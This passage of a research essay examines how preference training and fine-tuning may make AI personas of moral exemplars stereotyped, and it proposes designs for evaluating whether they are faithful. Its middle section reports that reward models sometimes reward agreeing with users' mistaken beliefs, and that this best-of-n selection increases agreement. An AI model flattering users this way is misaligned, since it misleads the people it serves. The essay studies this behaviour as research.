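The developer then has the language model write answers, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A model that pursues reward alone can drift into strange text that happens to score well, so the developer subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

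objective = average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. The number β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. This method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and its ideal result has a simple form:

trained probability ∝ starting probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

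The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose the starting model writes the gentler and the harsher Gandhi answer equally often. With β at 1, the trained model writes the gentler one 57% of the time, as often as raters chose it. That rises to 64% with β at 0.5 and 94% with β at 0.1. A weak penalty can therefore turn raters' slight preference into something the model does nearly every time.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when such training makes a behaviour more common. Under a strong penalty, this happens if answers that show the behaviour get a higher average reward than answers that don't. Under a weak penalty, a few answers with exceptionally high rewards can decide the outcome. If the starting model almost never or almost always shows the behaviour, there is little room for change. Their proofs assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation,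 which real training only approximates.

Some developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has the same objective but trains the model directly on the choices, without a separate reward model. Before using either method, developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. This earlier stage involves no pairwise choices, yet it accounts for much of the narrowing that people blame on raters.

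### A taste for typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper on the 2026 programme of the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that raters favour typical text. Typicality here means how probable a text is under a base model, one that has learned from ordinary writing but has had no training as an assistant. Psychologists have long known that people come to like things they have met before, and that they tend to take easily read statements as true. Zhang and colleagues express the effect on ratings as a formula:

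reward = true usefulness + α × log(probability of the text)

The weight α is zero if raters don't care about typicality and positive if they favour it. The full version adds a noise term that is the same for every answer to a question, so it doesn't affect which answer wins.

To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, and found that the more probable answer tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, with a standard error of about 0.07 in both cases. An answer's chance of winning rose from about 41% when it was one standard deviation less typical than its rival to about 59% when it was one standard deviation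 more typical.

Putting this reward into the formula for the trained model gives:

trained probability ∝ starting probability × e^((usefulness + α × log starting probability) ÷ β)

The exponential of a logarithm gives back the original number, so the typicality part becomes the starting probability raised to the power α/β. Combining it with the starting probability already in the formula gives:

trained probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + α/β) × e^(usefulness ÷ β)

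This step assumes that the starting model is also used to measure typicality. If α is positive, the exponent is above 1, and training widens the gap between common and rare answers even when they are equally useful.

In a hypothetical case, two answers are equally good, the starting model writes the more typical one twice as often as the other, and α is 0.5.

| Model | Exponent | Odds for the typical answer | Its share |
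|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| After training, β = 0.5 | 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| After training, β = 0.1 | 6 | 64 to 1 | 98% |

A rarer answer can survive this if it is better. In the example, if raters with no preference for typicality would choose it 59% of the time, it keeps its one-third share whatever the value of β. If they would choose it more often than that, training makes it more common.

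However, the estimates of 0.57 and 0.65 don't belong in this table. Zhang and colleagues fitted them to the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), whereas the derivation uses the probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, a per-token α of 0.57 corresponds to only 0.0057 in the derivation. Even with β at 0.1, the exponent would be 1.06, and odds of 2 to 1 would become about 2.1 to 1. The HelpSteer test is good evidence that typical text gets higher ratings, but it doesn't show that this preference is strong enough to produce the narrowing in the last row.

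### From typical text to a stereotyped persona

Raters who like typical text won't necessarily like a stereotyped Gandhi, because typical text and stereotyped text are different things. "Stay inside and call the police" is very typical advice about a mob, but nobody would think it sounded like Gandhi. Yoda's habit of putting the verb last is rare in English, but people expect it of Yoda.

The two come closer when the prompt names the person, because the formula uses the probability of an answer given its prompt. A base model told to answer as Gandhi will probably favour whatever its training text most often attributes to him. That should include "be the change", which millions of people have repeated. It may also include passages from his collected works, so an answer typical of text about Gandhi isn't necessarily unfaithful to him.

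Equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness, and clear, grammatical sentences also tend to be more probable. Part of the estimated α could therefore be a reasonable preference for good writing, which would count as polish in persona evaluation.

The HelpSteer raters were also judging helpfulness, not whether an answer sounded like a particular person, and what raters are asked to judge can affect their preferences. The general readers in the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues leaned towards prompted AI prose when judging quality, but not when comparing its style with a real passage. The experiment didn't measure typicality, so this is only weak evidence that a preference for familiar prose weakens when raters have something to compare it with.

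Developers often replace human raters with a language model, and a model trained to write predictably may also reward predictable writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of small open models through training, both as writers of short stories and as judges of the other family's stories. Training made the stories 7 to 9% less surprising per token in one family and 24 to 25% in the other, as measured by a base model from the opposite family. Nearly all of this change came with supervised fine-tuning.

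When the same models judged which story was better, training hardly changed their preference for predictable stories. The estimated increase was always below one percentage point, although with only ten writing prompts the data can't rule out an increase of about five points for the most unequal pairs. Training made the judges more sensitive to a story's length and to the order in which the stories appeared. It also left them unable to tell which story was "more creative". One judge, given a story and the same words in scrambled order, picked the scrambled version 87% of the time. A developer who asks a small model which answer sounds more like Gandhi could have the same problem.

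### Length, agreement and confidence

Typicality is one of several features that can earn reward without making an answer better. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. People, reward models and language-model judges then chose between the plain and exaggerated versions, and the researchers compared the people's choices with the models'.

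The reward models preferred the list in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier answer in 60.1%. People liked lists nearly as much, but on vagueness and jargon the reward models disagreed with the majority of people more than half the time. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was 0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people.

The reward models had exaggerated the raters' preference for jargon. In a sample of the models' training data, raters chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two answers contained any. This small preference may have come from expert answers that happened to use technical terms, but a reward model can learn to reward the terms themselves. Correcting the raters' bias would therefore not completely correct the reward model's.

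Researchers have studied length bias the longest. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight preference for longer answers, and other work in which model rankings changed substantially once researchers controlled for length. Removing the bias is hard because people often have good reason to want more detail, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges. When researchers balanced the training data for length, the reward model failed more than twice as often on questions where raters favoured the longer answer. For personas, though, a longer answer can be less faithful if the real person was brief, like the volunteer whom Guo and colleagues imitated.

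Raters also reward agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues analyzed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's views. Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models had learned this preference. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer while admitting to being unsure. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it.

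Agreeing with the user earned a higher average reward than correcting them on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Correcting earned more on the rest, so the reward models had not learned a general rule that the user is always right. When Shapira and colleagues had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, generating more candidates increased agreement on the first group of questions and reduced it on the others.

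Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour agreement because they find it kinder to the user or because they share the user's mistake. The second reason resembles projection. If it matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answers. The researchers offer this as a conjecture and did not test it. It would be worth testing on personas, because someone who asks a Gandhi persona about their own quarrel with a brother has an obvious interest in hearing that Gandhi takes their side.

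There is less evidence of a bias toward confidence. In 2023 Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo reported that an assertive tone affected how many factual errors people noticed in an answer, and found preliminary signs that training on human feedback made models more assertive. *Reward Bias Substitution* lists overconfidence among the known faults of reward models. Such a bias would disadvantage people who hedge, as the *Question Time* panellists often did.

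### Advisers that nearly always reassure

Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, looked for narrowing in finished models. By "persona" they mean the approach a reply takes, not an imitation of somebody. They distinguish five:

- A Healer comforts people while helping them face their situation and choose for themselves.
- A Stoic challenges them to the same end.
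- A Technician gives neutral, practical help.
- An Enabler comforts people in a way that lets them avoid the problem.
- A Doomer is harsh and offers no way forward.

Kumar and colleagues took 1,280 situations from Reddit and compared replies that the community had voted for with replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. An automatic judge classed 46.2% of the human replies as Healer, against 91.3 to 99.8% of the models' replies. They call this persona collapse. With other judges, the gap differed in size but not in direction. The human replies are a doubtful standard of good advice, since Reddit users also vote for entertaining cruelty, but they show that people respond differently to different situations.

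To find out where the reassurance comes from, the researchers had the same judge classify advice from each released stage of Olmo 3, a small open model.

| Stage of training | Healer replies |
|---|---|
| Base model | 26.9% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 70.2% |
| After DPO | 78.2% |
| Final model | 74.0% |

Most of the rise happened before the model had learned from any pairwise choices. DPO added eight points, and the last stage removed four. But raters' tastes could still have influenced Olmo indirectly, though nobody has traced this. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) report in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that the example answers for this version of Olmo 3 came partly from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had already trained on human preferences. Kumar and colleagues also warn that comparing released stages can't isolate the effect of any one training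 method.

Karouzos and colleagues found that the choice of example answers strongly affects how much variety a model loses in training. They measured how much the meaning of 16 answers to the same prompt varied, across 15 tasks. One version of Olmo 3, trained to imitate the reasoning of just two other models, lost 62% of the base model's variety during supervised fine-tuning and another 4% during DPO. A version trained on more varied examples lost 38% and then 23% in the same stages. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the human answers they are meant to match, and that fine-tuning can increase variety where it is too low and reduce it where it is too high.

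Kumar and colleagues also tried to restore the variety by training Olmo to imitate the human replies. This worked, but it made the advice worse. Where the human reply had been a constructive challenge, 57 to 68% of the imitations were merely harsh. In a blind comparison, 178 people who said they had experience of giving advice ranked each imitation model above the ordinary one only about a quarter of the time, whether they were asked what the advice seeker would want now or what would help in the longer term.

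A better method was to have Olmo write its own replies, keep those whose approach was closest to the human one, train on them, and then train for quality with an automatic judge. Another 159 people ranked this model above the ordinary one 49.5% of the time for immediate appeal and 56.3% for longer-term help. They also thought its advice slightly more likely to do harm. The difference between the two rankings is small, but it shows that raters can value a more challenging adviser when asked about longer-term help, which training on immediate appeal alone would have missed.

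Unlike these comparisons, the experiment in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) changed one part of the training, the cultural values it favoured, and held the rest fixed. The researchers trained copies of three models to prefer one side in everyday decisions where, for example, one option favoured individual freedom and the other favoured the group. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, including those about areas of life not covered in training. With more training, they also became worse at arguing for or choosing the other side when told to. In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify the answer that expressed the view it had been told to take.

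The experiment by Dierking and colleagues shows that one-sided training can by itself narrow what a model says by default and what it can be told to say. The effect appeared with supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO, so it doesn't depend on pairwise choices. Because the researchers chose the favoured side themselves, the experiment can't show how one-sided real raters are. If ratings did push a model steadily towards gentle advice, it might play Gandhi gently even when told to be demanding. In the experiment, extra practice at recognising which answer fits which view restored much of the models' flexibility but left their defaults mostly unchanged.

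### Political personas that exaggerate

Caricature can also come from the instructions that define a persona. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, built personas from real Americans' answers to a 2020 election survey and let up to 500 of them post, share and follow one another on a simulated Twitter. Each persona was a list of statements about one respondent, covering details such as age, religion, party and vote. The respondent's rating of a politician or group became "You love" them if it was 90 or more out of 100, and "You hate" them if it was 10 or less.

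Before the simulation started, the personas answered questions about the two parties. The gap between their feelings towards the two was 15 points wider than among the people they represented. Every Democratic persona called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every Republican persona said the same of Democrats. On the simulated platform, almost no persona followed anyone from the other party.

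The researchers then removed statements from the personas and kept everything else the same. Without the lists of loves and hates, the gap in feelings matched the survey, but the personas still attributed every bad quality to the other side. That changed only when the researchers also removed the statement of party membership. When they removed the vote too, the share of follows that crossed party lines approached the 21.5% that an earlier study had found among American legislators on Twitter. No version matched all the real-world figures, and the versions that behaved most realistically on the platform had less polarised feelings than the survey respondents.

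Only the statements changed, so this is firm evidence that they caused much of the exaggeration. The result held for all four models in the experiment. It is less certain why the statements have so much influence. Michailidis and colleagues suggest that a survey records a person's position on every question but not how much they care about it, and that a model treats each position as something to act on all the time. They didn't compare models before and after preference training, so the experiment gives no evidence that raters contributed to the exaggeration.

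The same thing could happen to a persona of a moral exemplar. A developer might begin a Gandhi prompt with "You are deeply committed to non-violence." This is true of Gandhi, but it may lead the model to bring up non-violence when someone asks about diet.

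## Evaluation designs that separate fidelity from stereotype

An answer Gandhi really gave may also fit his popular image, so a high rating for it doesn't show whether the rater was judging fidelity or stereotype. Researchers can separate the two by including genuine answers that most people wouldn't expect and false answers that fit the stereotype.

### A protocol for one exemplar

Gandhi himself would be a poor subject, because almost everything he wrote is online and language models have probably read it. Suppose instead that a famous peace campaigner has died and left an archive of unpublished letters in which she answered strangers' moral questions. Most people have an idea of how she sounded, but no model has seen the letters. A researcher could then run this experiment:

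1. Collect 100 of the letters with the questions they answer, and remove names, places and anything else that would identify the writer.
2. Summarise the position of each letter in one plain sentence. Have non-experts read the questions and summaries and rate how much they would have expected the campaigner to take each position. Keep the 20 most expected answers and the 20 least expected.
3. Have a model answer these 40 questions many times in the campaigner's voice. Summarise and rate the imitations in the same way, then keep one expected and one unexpected imitation per question. A scholar discards any unexpected imitation that happens to state her real position.
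4. Match the imitations to the letters in length. Have people who don't know whose voice the model is imitating rate how well written each answer is, and replace imitations that are much smoother or clumsier than the letters.
5. Show a new group of non-experts one answer to each question without revealing its source. Each person sees ten expected and ten unexpected letters, and ten imitations of each kind. Tell them that half the answers are genuine, and ask how likely it is, from 1 to 5, that the campaigner wrote each one.

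The experiment needs separate groups because people who have just rated how expected an answer is will probably keep using that standard. The first group reads summaries because, if they read the full letters, they might rate how authentic each one sounded, and the researcher would then be using authenticity ratings to predict authenticity ratings. Summaries capture positions but not wording, so the researcher would have to measure a taste for aphorisms separately.

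Chance also affects the ratings in steps 2 and 3, so answers with extreme scores will look less extreme to new raters. A new group of raters should rate the final set again to check that the letters and imitations are still equally expected.

Nobody seems to have run the whole experiment on a moral exemplar, but researchers have tried several parts of it. Dennett wrote new answers for Schwitzgebel and colleagues, who trimmed the model's answers to a similar length. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested whether language models can recognise AI-written German text. The human-written texts were chat messages that students wrote for the project and never published, and articles from a local newspaper that was apparently not available in digital form. One model extracted the key facts, length and number of paragraphs from each newspaper article, and another wrote a new article to match.

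### What the four averages can show

Suppose the final group gives these average ratings. The numbers are invented.

| | Expected | Unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Imitation | 4.1 | 2.6 |

Genuine answers average 3.55 and imitations 3.35, so authenticity adds 0.20. Expected answers average 4.15 and unexpected ones 2.75, so expectedness adds 1.40. These raters can recognise the campaigner slightly, but their expectations affect the ratings seven times as much as authenticity does.

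The decisive comparison is between unexpected genuine answers, which scored 2.9, and expected imitations, which scored 4.1. A rater who knows the record and a rater who relies on the stereotype would both prefer an expected genuine answer to an unexpected imitation. If both answers are equally expected, the stereotype gives no reason to prefer either, and a tie could also come from guessing. The two raters choose opposite answers only when the genuine answer is unexpected and the imitation is expected. Independent noise can't produce a consistent preference for the imitation, and neither can polish if the answers were successfully matched for it. The imitations scored 1.2 points higher, which is the effect of expectedness minus the effect of authenticity.

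Comparing expected letters with expected imitations is less informative. When the campaigner said what everyone would expect, an expected imitation usually takes the same position, so a rating of 4.1 may be partly deserved. On the 20 questions where she said something unexpected, the expected imitation usually contradicts her.

The researcher should also ask raters for their own opinions beforehand to check for projection. The experiment needs many letters as well as many raters, since even a thousand people rating two letters would reveal little about the other letters.

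Expectedness can't help raters identify the author when there are equal numbers of each kind of answer. Outside the experiment, it may be a sensible guide, and the harm from relying on it depends on how often the campaigner surprised people. With these averages, an imitator who always gave expected answers would score 4.1. The campaigner would score higher only if more than 92% of her own answers were expected. If 80% were, she would average 3.94.

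### Telling one exemplar from another

Raters can also seem to know an exemplar when they only know what such people are usually like. In the 1950s psychologists often measured how well someone understood another person by having them predict that person's answers to a questionnaire. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, a report version of a well-known 1955 paper, showed that the errors in such predictions have four components:

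- Elevation is whether the judge's predictions are too high or too low overall.
- Differential elevation is whether the judge knows which people give higher answers overall.
- Stereotype accuracy is whether the judge knows which answers are common among the people in question.
- Differential accuracy is whether the judge knows how each person departs from that common pattern.

Stereotype accuracy in this sense is knowledge of a group's real average, but it can be mistaken for knowledge of an individual. Suppose three exemplars rate their agreement with three statements from 1 to 7, and a judge predicts that each exemplar will give the group's average ratings.

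| Statement | Exemplar A | Exemplar B | Exemplar C | Judge's prediction for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgive people who wrong you | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Break unjust laws | 7 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Give away most of your money | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The judge's predictions correlate with the exemplars' answers at 0.71 on average, although the judge can't tell the three exemplars apart. Later researchers distinguish normative accuracy, which comes from knowing what the typical person is like, from distinctive accuracy, which comes from knowing the particular person being judged. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* makes the same point about personality judgments, where overall agreement can be high just because most people resemble the average person.

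Cronbach also explained why a judge with weak evidence may do better by ignoring individual differences. Suppose a teacher estimates pupils' IQs, which have a standard deviation of 16, and the estimates correlate with the true scores at 0.4. If the teacher gives everyone the class average, the average squared error is 256. If the teacher spreads the estimates as widely as the true scores, the error rises to 307. The best spread is a standard deviation of 0.4 × 16, or 6.4, which lowers the error to 215. A rater who has only a vague idea of what distinguishes Gandhi from other peacemakers may similarly make fewer mistakes by judging him as a typical peacemaker, but the resulting ratings provide little evidence about Gandhi.

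Researchers can test for differential accuracy by showing raters an answer and asking which of several exemplars gave it. The exemplars should be similar, such as Gandhi, Martin Luther King Jr., John Woolman and Leo Tolstoy, who all opposed violence, so that knowing Gandhi was peaceful doesn't help a rater choose among them. Researchers also have to remove clues such as place names and count how often raters choose each exemplar, because raters who choose Gandhi for 60% of all answers will get about 60% of his right even if they can't recognise him.

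This test can catch a persona that sounds like a generic saint, but a caricature may score well on it. A Gandhi persona that mentions spinning wheels in every answer is easier to identify than the real Gandhi. Researchers should therefore run the test on genuine answers too. Suppose guessing would give 25%, and informed raters correctly assign 55% of the genuine answers. If they correctly assign only 30% of the persona's answers, the persona is too generic. If they correctly assign 85%, it is probably exaggerated.

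*Back in Style* (Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study that used a similar task with fictional roles. People identified a speaker's role about 91% of the time, compared with about 69% for the best model judge. They probably had to use what the characters said as well as how they said it, so we can't use these figures to predict how well raters would tell four pacifists apart.

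### Comparing useful cues with the cues raters use

The two-by-two experiment can show that raters depend on their expectations, but not which features of the text they respond to. The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model addresses that question by treating a judgment as an inference from visible cues about something hidden, such as who wrote an answer. Judges may rely on cues that are good evidence of the truth or on cues that are not.

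To apply it to the campaigner, a researcher would score every answer for features such as its share of aphorisms, its average sentence length, and whether it asks the reader to give something up. One statistical model then uses these cues to predict which answers are genuine, and another uses the same cues to predict the ratings. The lens model equation connects the two:

r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

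- r, called achievement, is the correlation between the ratings and the truth.
- Rₑ is how well the cues predict the truth, so it sets a limit on what anyone could learn from them.
- Rₛ is how well the cues predict the ratings, which is high when raters use the cues consistently.
- G is the correlation between the two models' predictions. It is high when raters give the cues the right weights and negative when they use them the wrong way round.
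- C is the correlation between what the two models leave unexplained. It is positive if raters pick up on something real that the researcher didn't measure.

Ratings can be equally poor for quite different reasons. This table uses invented values, with C at zero.

| Situation | Rₑ | Rₛ | G | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters judge well | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| Raters are inconsistent | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.13 |
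| The answers contain few useful cues | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.14 |
| Raters share a mistaken idea | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

Averaging more raters helps when they are inconsistent, and longer answers may help when cues are scarce, but neither does much to correct a mistaken idea. If G is low, the raters' weights show what the mistake is. A heavy weight on aphorisms would suggest a stereotype of the campaigner, while a heavy weight on fluency would suggest a preference for polished answers. The researcher could confirm this by attributing the same answers to someone else, as in the random-speaker control with the *Question Time* panellists, because a preference for polish shouldn't depend on the name.

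Jakesch and colleagues have already made this kind of comparison for AI-generated text in general. Laubrock applied the lens model to language models as judges. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote messages in the style of a private student group chat, and small open models had to tell these from the students' own messages. After training as assistants, most of the judges treated long words, nouns, adjectives and hard-to-read sentences as signs of AI, even though the AI messages in these chats were less formal than the students'. One judge, Qwen3, used the cues backwards both before that training (G = −0.53) and after it (G = −0.61). People who judged the messages in a separate experiment did much better, ranking a random AI message as more likely to be AI than a random human one 82% of the time.

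Laubrock suggests that the judges had an outdated stereotype of AI writing as formal and impersonal. That would explain the errors, but the experiment couldn't test it directly, and one of the six judges, OLMo 2, used the cues in the opposite way. Lens models are also correlational, so if aphorisms tend to be short, a preference for short sentences can look like a preference for aphorisms.

Cues that are valid for one kind of text can mislead with another. After Laubrock trained a model on 2,000 correctly labelled news texts, it became better at recognising AI-written newspaper and textbook passages but ranked the chat messages the wrong way round. Similarly, the cues an evaluator learns from the campaigner's letters may not help them recognise her in her speeches.

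### Finding raters who know the record

A researcher could avoid some of these problems by screening raters with a short quiz of genuine and false statements. None of the persona studies discussed so far did this, so its benefit for persona ratings is unproven.

Too many lucky guessers pass a short quiz when knowledge is rare. Suppose 50 people in a panel of 1,000 know the campaigner's writings well enough to get 90% of true-or-false items right, and the other 950 guess. With ten items and a pass mark of eight, about 46 of the knowledgeable people pass, but so do about 52 of the guessers. With twenty items and a pass mark of sixteen, about 48 knowledgeable people and only six guessers pass. The researcher still has to pay a thousand people to find 54, and some of them may look up the answers or ask a language model.

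The choice of quiz items matters more than their number. The quiz should include true statements that sound wrong, such as that Gandhi preferred violence to cowardice, and false ones that sound right, such as that he wrote the slogan "be the change". A quiz about famous facts would select people who know the popular image well. As with the criterion of dissimilarity, the surprising items are the most informative, and someone who relies on a stereotype would score below chance on them.

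An expert panel costs more per judgment, and some exemplars have only a handful of experts. The Dennett experiment suggests that people with some knowledge may do as well as experts, and that experts can agree on a wrong answer. A panel should therefore include scholars who disagree about the exemplar, and each should cite a passage for any low score. For exemplars from living communities, researchers could recruit members as judges, as in the Imitation Game.

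### Scoring answers against sources

Checkers can also compare an answer directly with the record. They split the answer into separate claims about what the person believed or did, search for relevant passages, and mark each claim as supported, contradicted or not found. They also have to check each passage's date and whether the passage supports the persona's advice. That support was in doubt in the JaleesBench case of the two brothers.

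Researchers have checked personas against much simpler records than a moral exemplar's. In *S2-MAS*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built personas of households from survey data, and six people checked 100 of them against 44 recorded fields such as income and debt. The average score was 4.57 out of 5. The checkers gave the top score for coverage of important facts in 591 of 600 ratings, but were stricter about unsupported inferences, which averaged 4.29. Gandhi's collected works, unlike a list of 44 fields, are too long for a checker to read in full. If 40 answers contain four claims each and each claim takes ten minutes to check, one checker needs about 27 hours.

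A claim missing from the record may still be true, because people say many things that no one writes down. If the scoring penalises every unsupported claim, developers will favour personas that stick to quotations. Checkers should also look for omissions. A Gandhi persona that talks only about love and forgiveness might make no false claims while leaving out every demand he made on his followers.

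Language models could do this checking much more cheaply, but researchers first need to know which errors the models detect. To test this, Li and colleagues put one known error into each of the 100 personas, left the record unchanged, and asked two model judges, DeepSeek Flash and GLM Flash, to score the results. The table gives the share of usable cases in which each judge lowered the relevant score by at least one point.

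| Planted error | DeepSeek Flash | GLM Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Changed fact | 72% | 100% |
| Unsupported addition | 44% | 96% |
| Omission | 8% | 100% |
| Contradiction | 76% | 96% |

DeepSeek Flash caught only 2 of 24 planted omissions, while GLM Flash caught all 24. Before the errors were planted, the two judges had given identical scores in 498 of 500 cases, and each was within one point of the human average 94% of the time. Almost every persona was good then, so a judge that always gave a 5 for coverage would also have agreed with people.

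Despite its advantages, GLM Flash often marked down qualities that a persona's contradiction hadn't affected. Only 58% of its scores for those qualities stayed at 4 or above, compared with all of DeepSeek Flash's. A developer who wants to know what is wrong with a persona might prefer to use both judges.

The planted errors concerned household finances and were unrelated to anyone's popular image. For a moral exemplar, researchers could plant some errors that fit the popular image and others that contradict it. For example, they could have Gandhi reject all violence, although he preferred violence to cowardice, and also have him approve of revenge. A judge that notices the revenge but misses the blanket rejection of violence is probably relying on the stereotype. Researchers could give the same test to human raters, whose sensitivity to errors is just as uncertain.

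### Measuring style with software

Stylometry uses software to measure writing habits, which avoids raters' preferences. Konnelly and colleagues at the software company Dialpad applied it to conversations between customer-service systems and language models playing eight invented customers, such as an anxious inquirer and a frustrated complainer. The software counted sequences of two to four characters in each conversation, gave more weight to distinctive ones, and measured the similarity of every pair of conversations. The score was the probability that two conversations by the same customer were more alike than two by different customers, so a score of 0.5 means the personas were indistinguishable.

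The researchers compared two kinds of instructions. One described a customer with adjectives and example phrases, while the other set some rules of behaviour and specified how often the customer should do things like hedge, ask questions and use capitals. Specifying rates raised GPT-5 mini's score from 0.45 to 0.64 and Claude Opus 5's from 0.57 to 0.67, but hardly affected Google's models. When the researchers shuffled the customers' names, the score fell to about 0.5, as expected if the software was detecting real differences between the customers.

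Some of Google's models scored as low as 0.41, which is surprisingly low for a measure of similarity. A likely reason is that each customer had only one conversation about each topic, so two conversations by the same customer never shared a topic, while conversations by different customers sometimes did. Anyone who applies the method to the campaigner should compare answers on equally different topics.

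The software also needs plenty of text. Across the five customer-service systems, conversation length had a correlation of 0.79 with how easily the conversations could be told apart. Customers whose style consisted mainly of leaving things out, like the busy multitasker, remained hard to distinguish, and a plain-spoken exemplar might be too.

Konnelly and colleagues warn that a faithful style isn't necessarily a natural one. Models met their targets for politeness by repeating "Thank you so much!" The targets also came from a written specification rather than a real person's habits. For the campaigner, software could compare the persona's rates with those in her letters, though this would measure only wording. It would need to penalise rates that are too high as well as too low, because otherwise it would reward a persona that overuses her favourite words, as happened in Zhu's study.

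### Asking raters to penalise caricature

A much easier remedy is to tell raters that exaggeration counts as an error. *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026), which rewrites messages to chatbots in the voices of invented users, did this. It showed AI experts a description of a user's style and a rewritten message, and asked, "How well does the message match the described style, without caricature?" The average of 151 ratings was 3.63 out of 5.

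This tells us little about whether the instruction works. Only 11 people or sessions contributed, mostly one per language, and nobody answered a version of the question without the warning. The wording also combines two judgments, so a 2 could mean that the style was wrong or that it was overdone. Separate questions would fix that. Helping raters recognise an exaggeration of a real person would be harder, since they would need to read some of the person's writing first.

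There is better evidence for instructions to the model. Doan and colleagues' rewriting prompt already warned the model not to exaggerate or caricature the user. They then added a limit of two markers per message, such as greetings, emoji or slang. With the limit, one model judge rated 88–89% of the messages natural, up from 83–84%. The same judge rated 94% of real users' messages natural. But the share of messages that adopted the intended style fell from 63–65% to 53–58%. The right limit for an exemplar would have to come from the record, because some people do write in aphorisms.

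Doan and colleagues also found the kind of reversal that the two-by-two experiment is designed to detect. They took 182 real messages to chatbots, had a model rewrite each one in a described style, and asked three model judges which version read more like something a real person had typed. They counted a win only if the judge chose the same version in both orders.

| Judge | Chose the rewrite | Chose the real message |
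|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 67.6% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 41.8% | 16.5% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 51.1% | 27.5% |

The rewrites contained greetings, slang and emoji several times more often than real users' messages do. When the model rewrote the messages without style instructions, all three judges preferred the real ones. The judges therefore seem to have rewarded an exaggerated idea of how people type. Polish is unlikely to explain this, because the rewrites they preferred were more casual than the real messages. The judges were models assessing anonymous users, so human raters might not make the same mistake about a person they have heard of.

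### Famous texts, divided experts and new questions

The protocol needs genuine answers that the model hasn't seen, which are scarce for the most famous exemplars. If a model has memorised a letter, its imitation may copy parts of it, as the AI "Chaucer" poem copied lines from *The Canterbury Tales*. A model judge could also recognise the letter instead of assessing it. Researchers can test for memorisation by giving the model the first half of a text and checking whether it continues word for word, but a model that fails to do so may still have seen the text.

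Living exemplars can write new answers, and archives may hold unpublished letters from dead ones. Those letters may not be typical, because people are often franker in private and families sometimes keep the letters that least fit the public image out of print. The unpublished letters could therefore make an exemplar seem more surprising than the published record does.

Experts' theories are less of a problem when the test has a known answer. In the two-by-two experiment, the archive establishes which answers are genuine, and scholars only help to check the imitations. If every scholar prefers an imitation to the real letter, the researcher can see that they are wrong. Source-based scoring relies more on the scholars' judgment, because two of them can read the same passage differently, but each has to cite the passage.

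Researchers can't verify what an exemplar would have said about a question that arose after their death, but they can partly address this by withholding some of the record. For example, they could give a model the campaigner's letters up to 1975 and ask it questions that she first answered in the 1980s. Good predictions would be evidence that the model can extend her reasoning to new cases. Researchers have withheld living people's survey answers in a similar way, with modest results, but this version for moral exemplars is a proposal. The test would also penalise a model for failing to predict a change of mind that surprised the campaigner's friends.

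Even that test is unavailable for gene editing, so Gandhi scholars can score only the reasons an answer gives. If half the scholars give the answer a 5 and the other half a 1, the evaluation should report both scores, because an average of 3 would suggest a mediocre imitation rather than a disagreement about what Gandhi would have thought.
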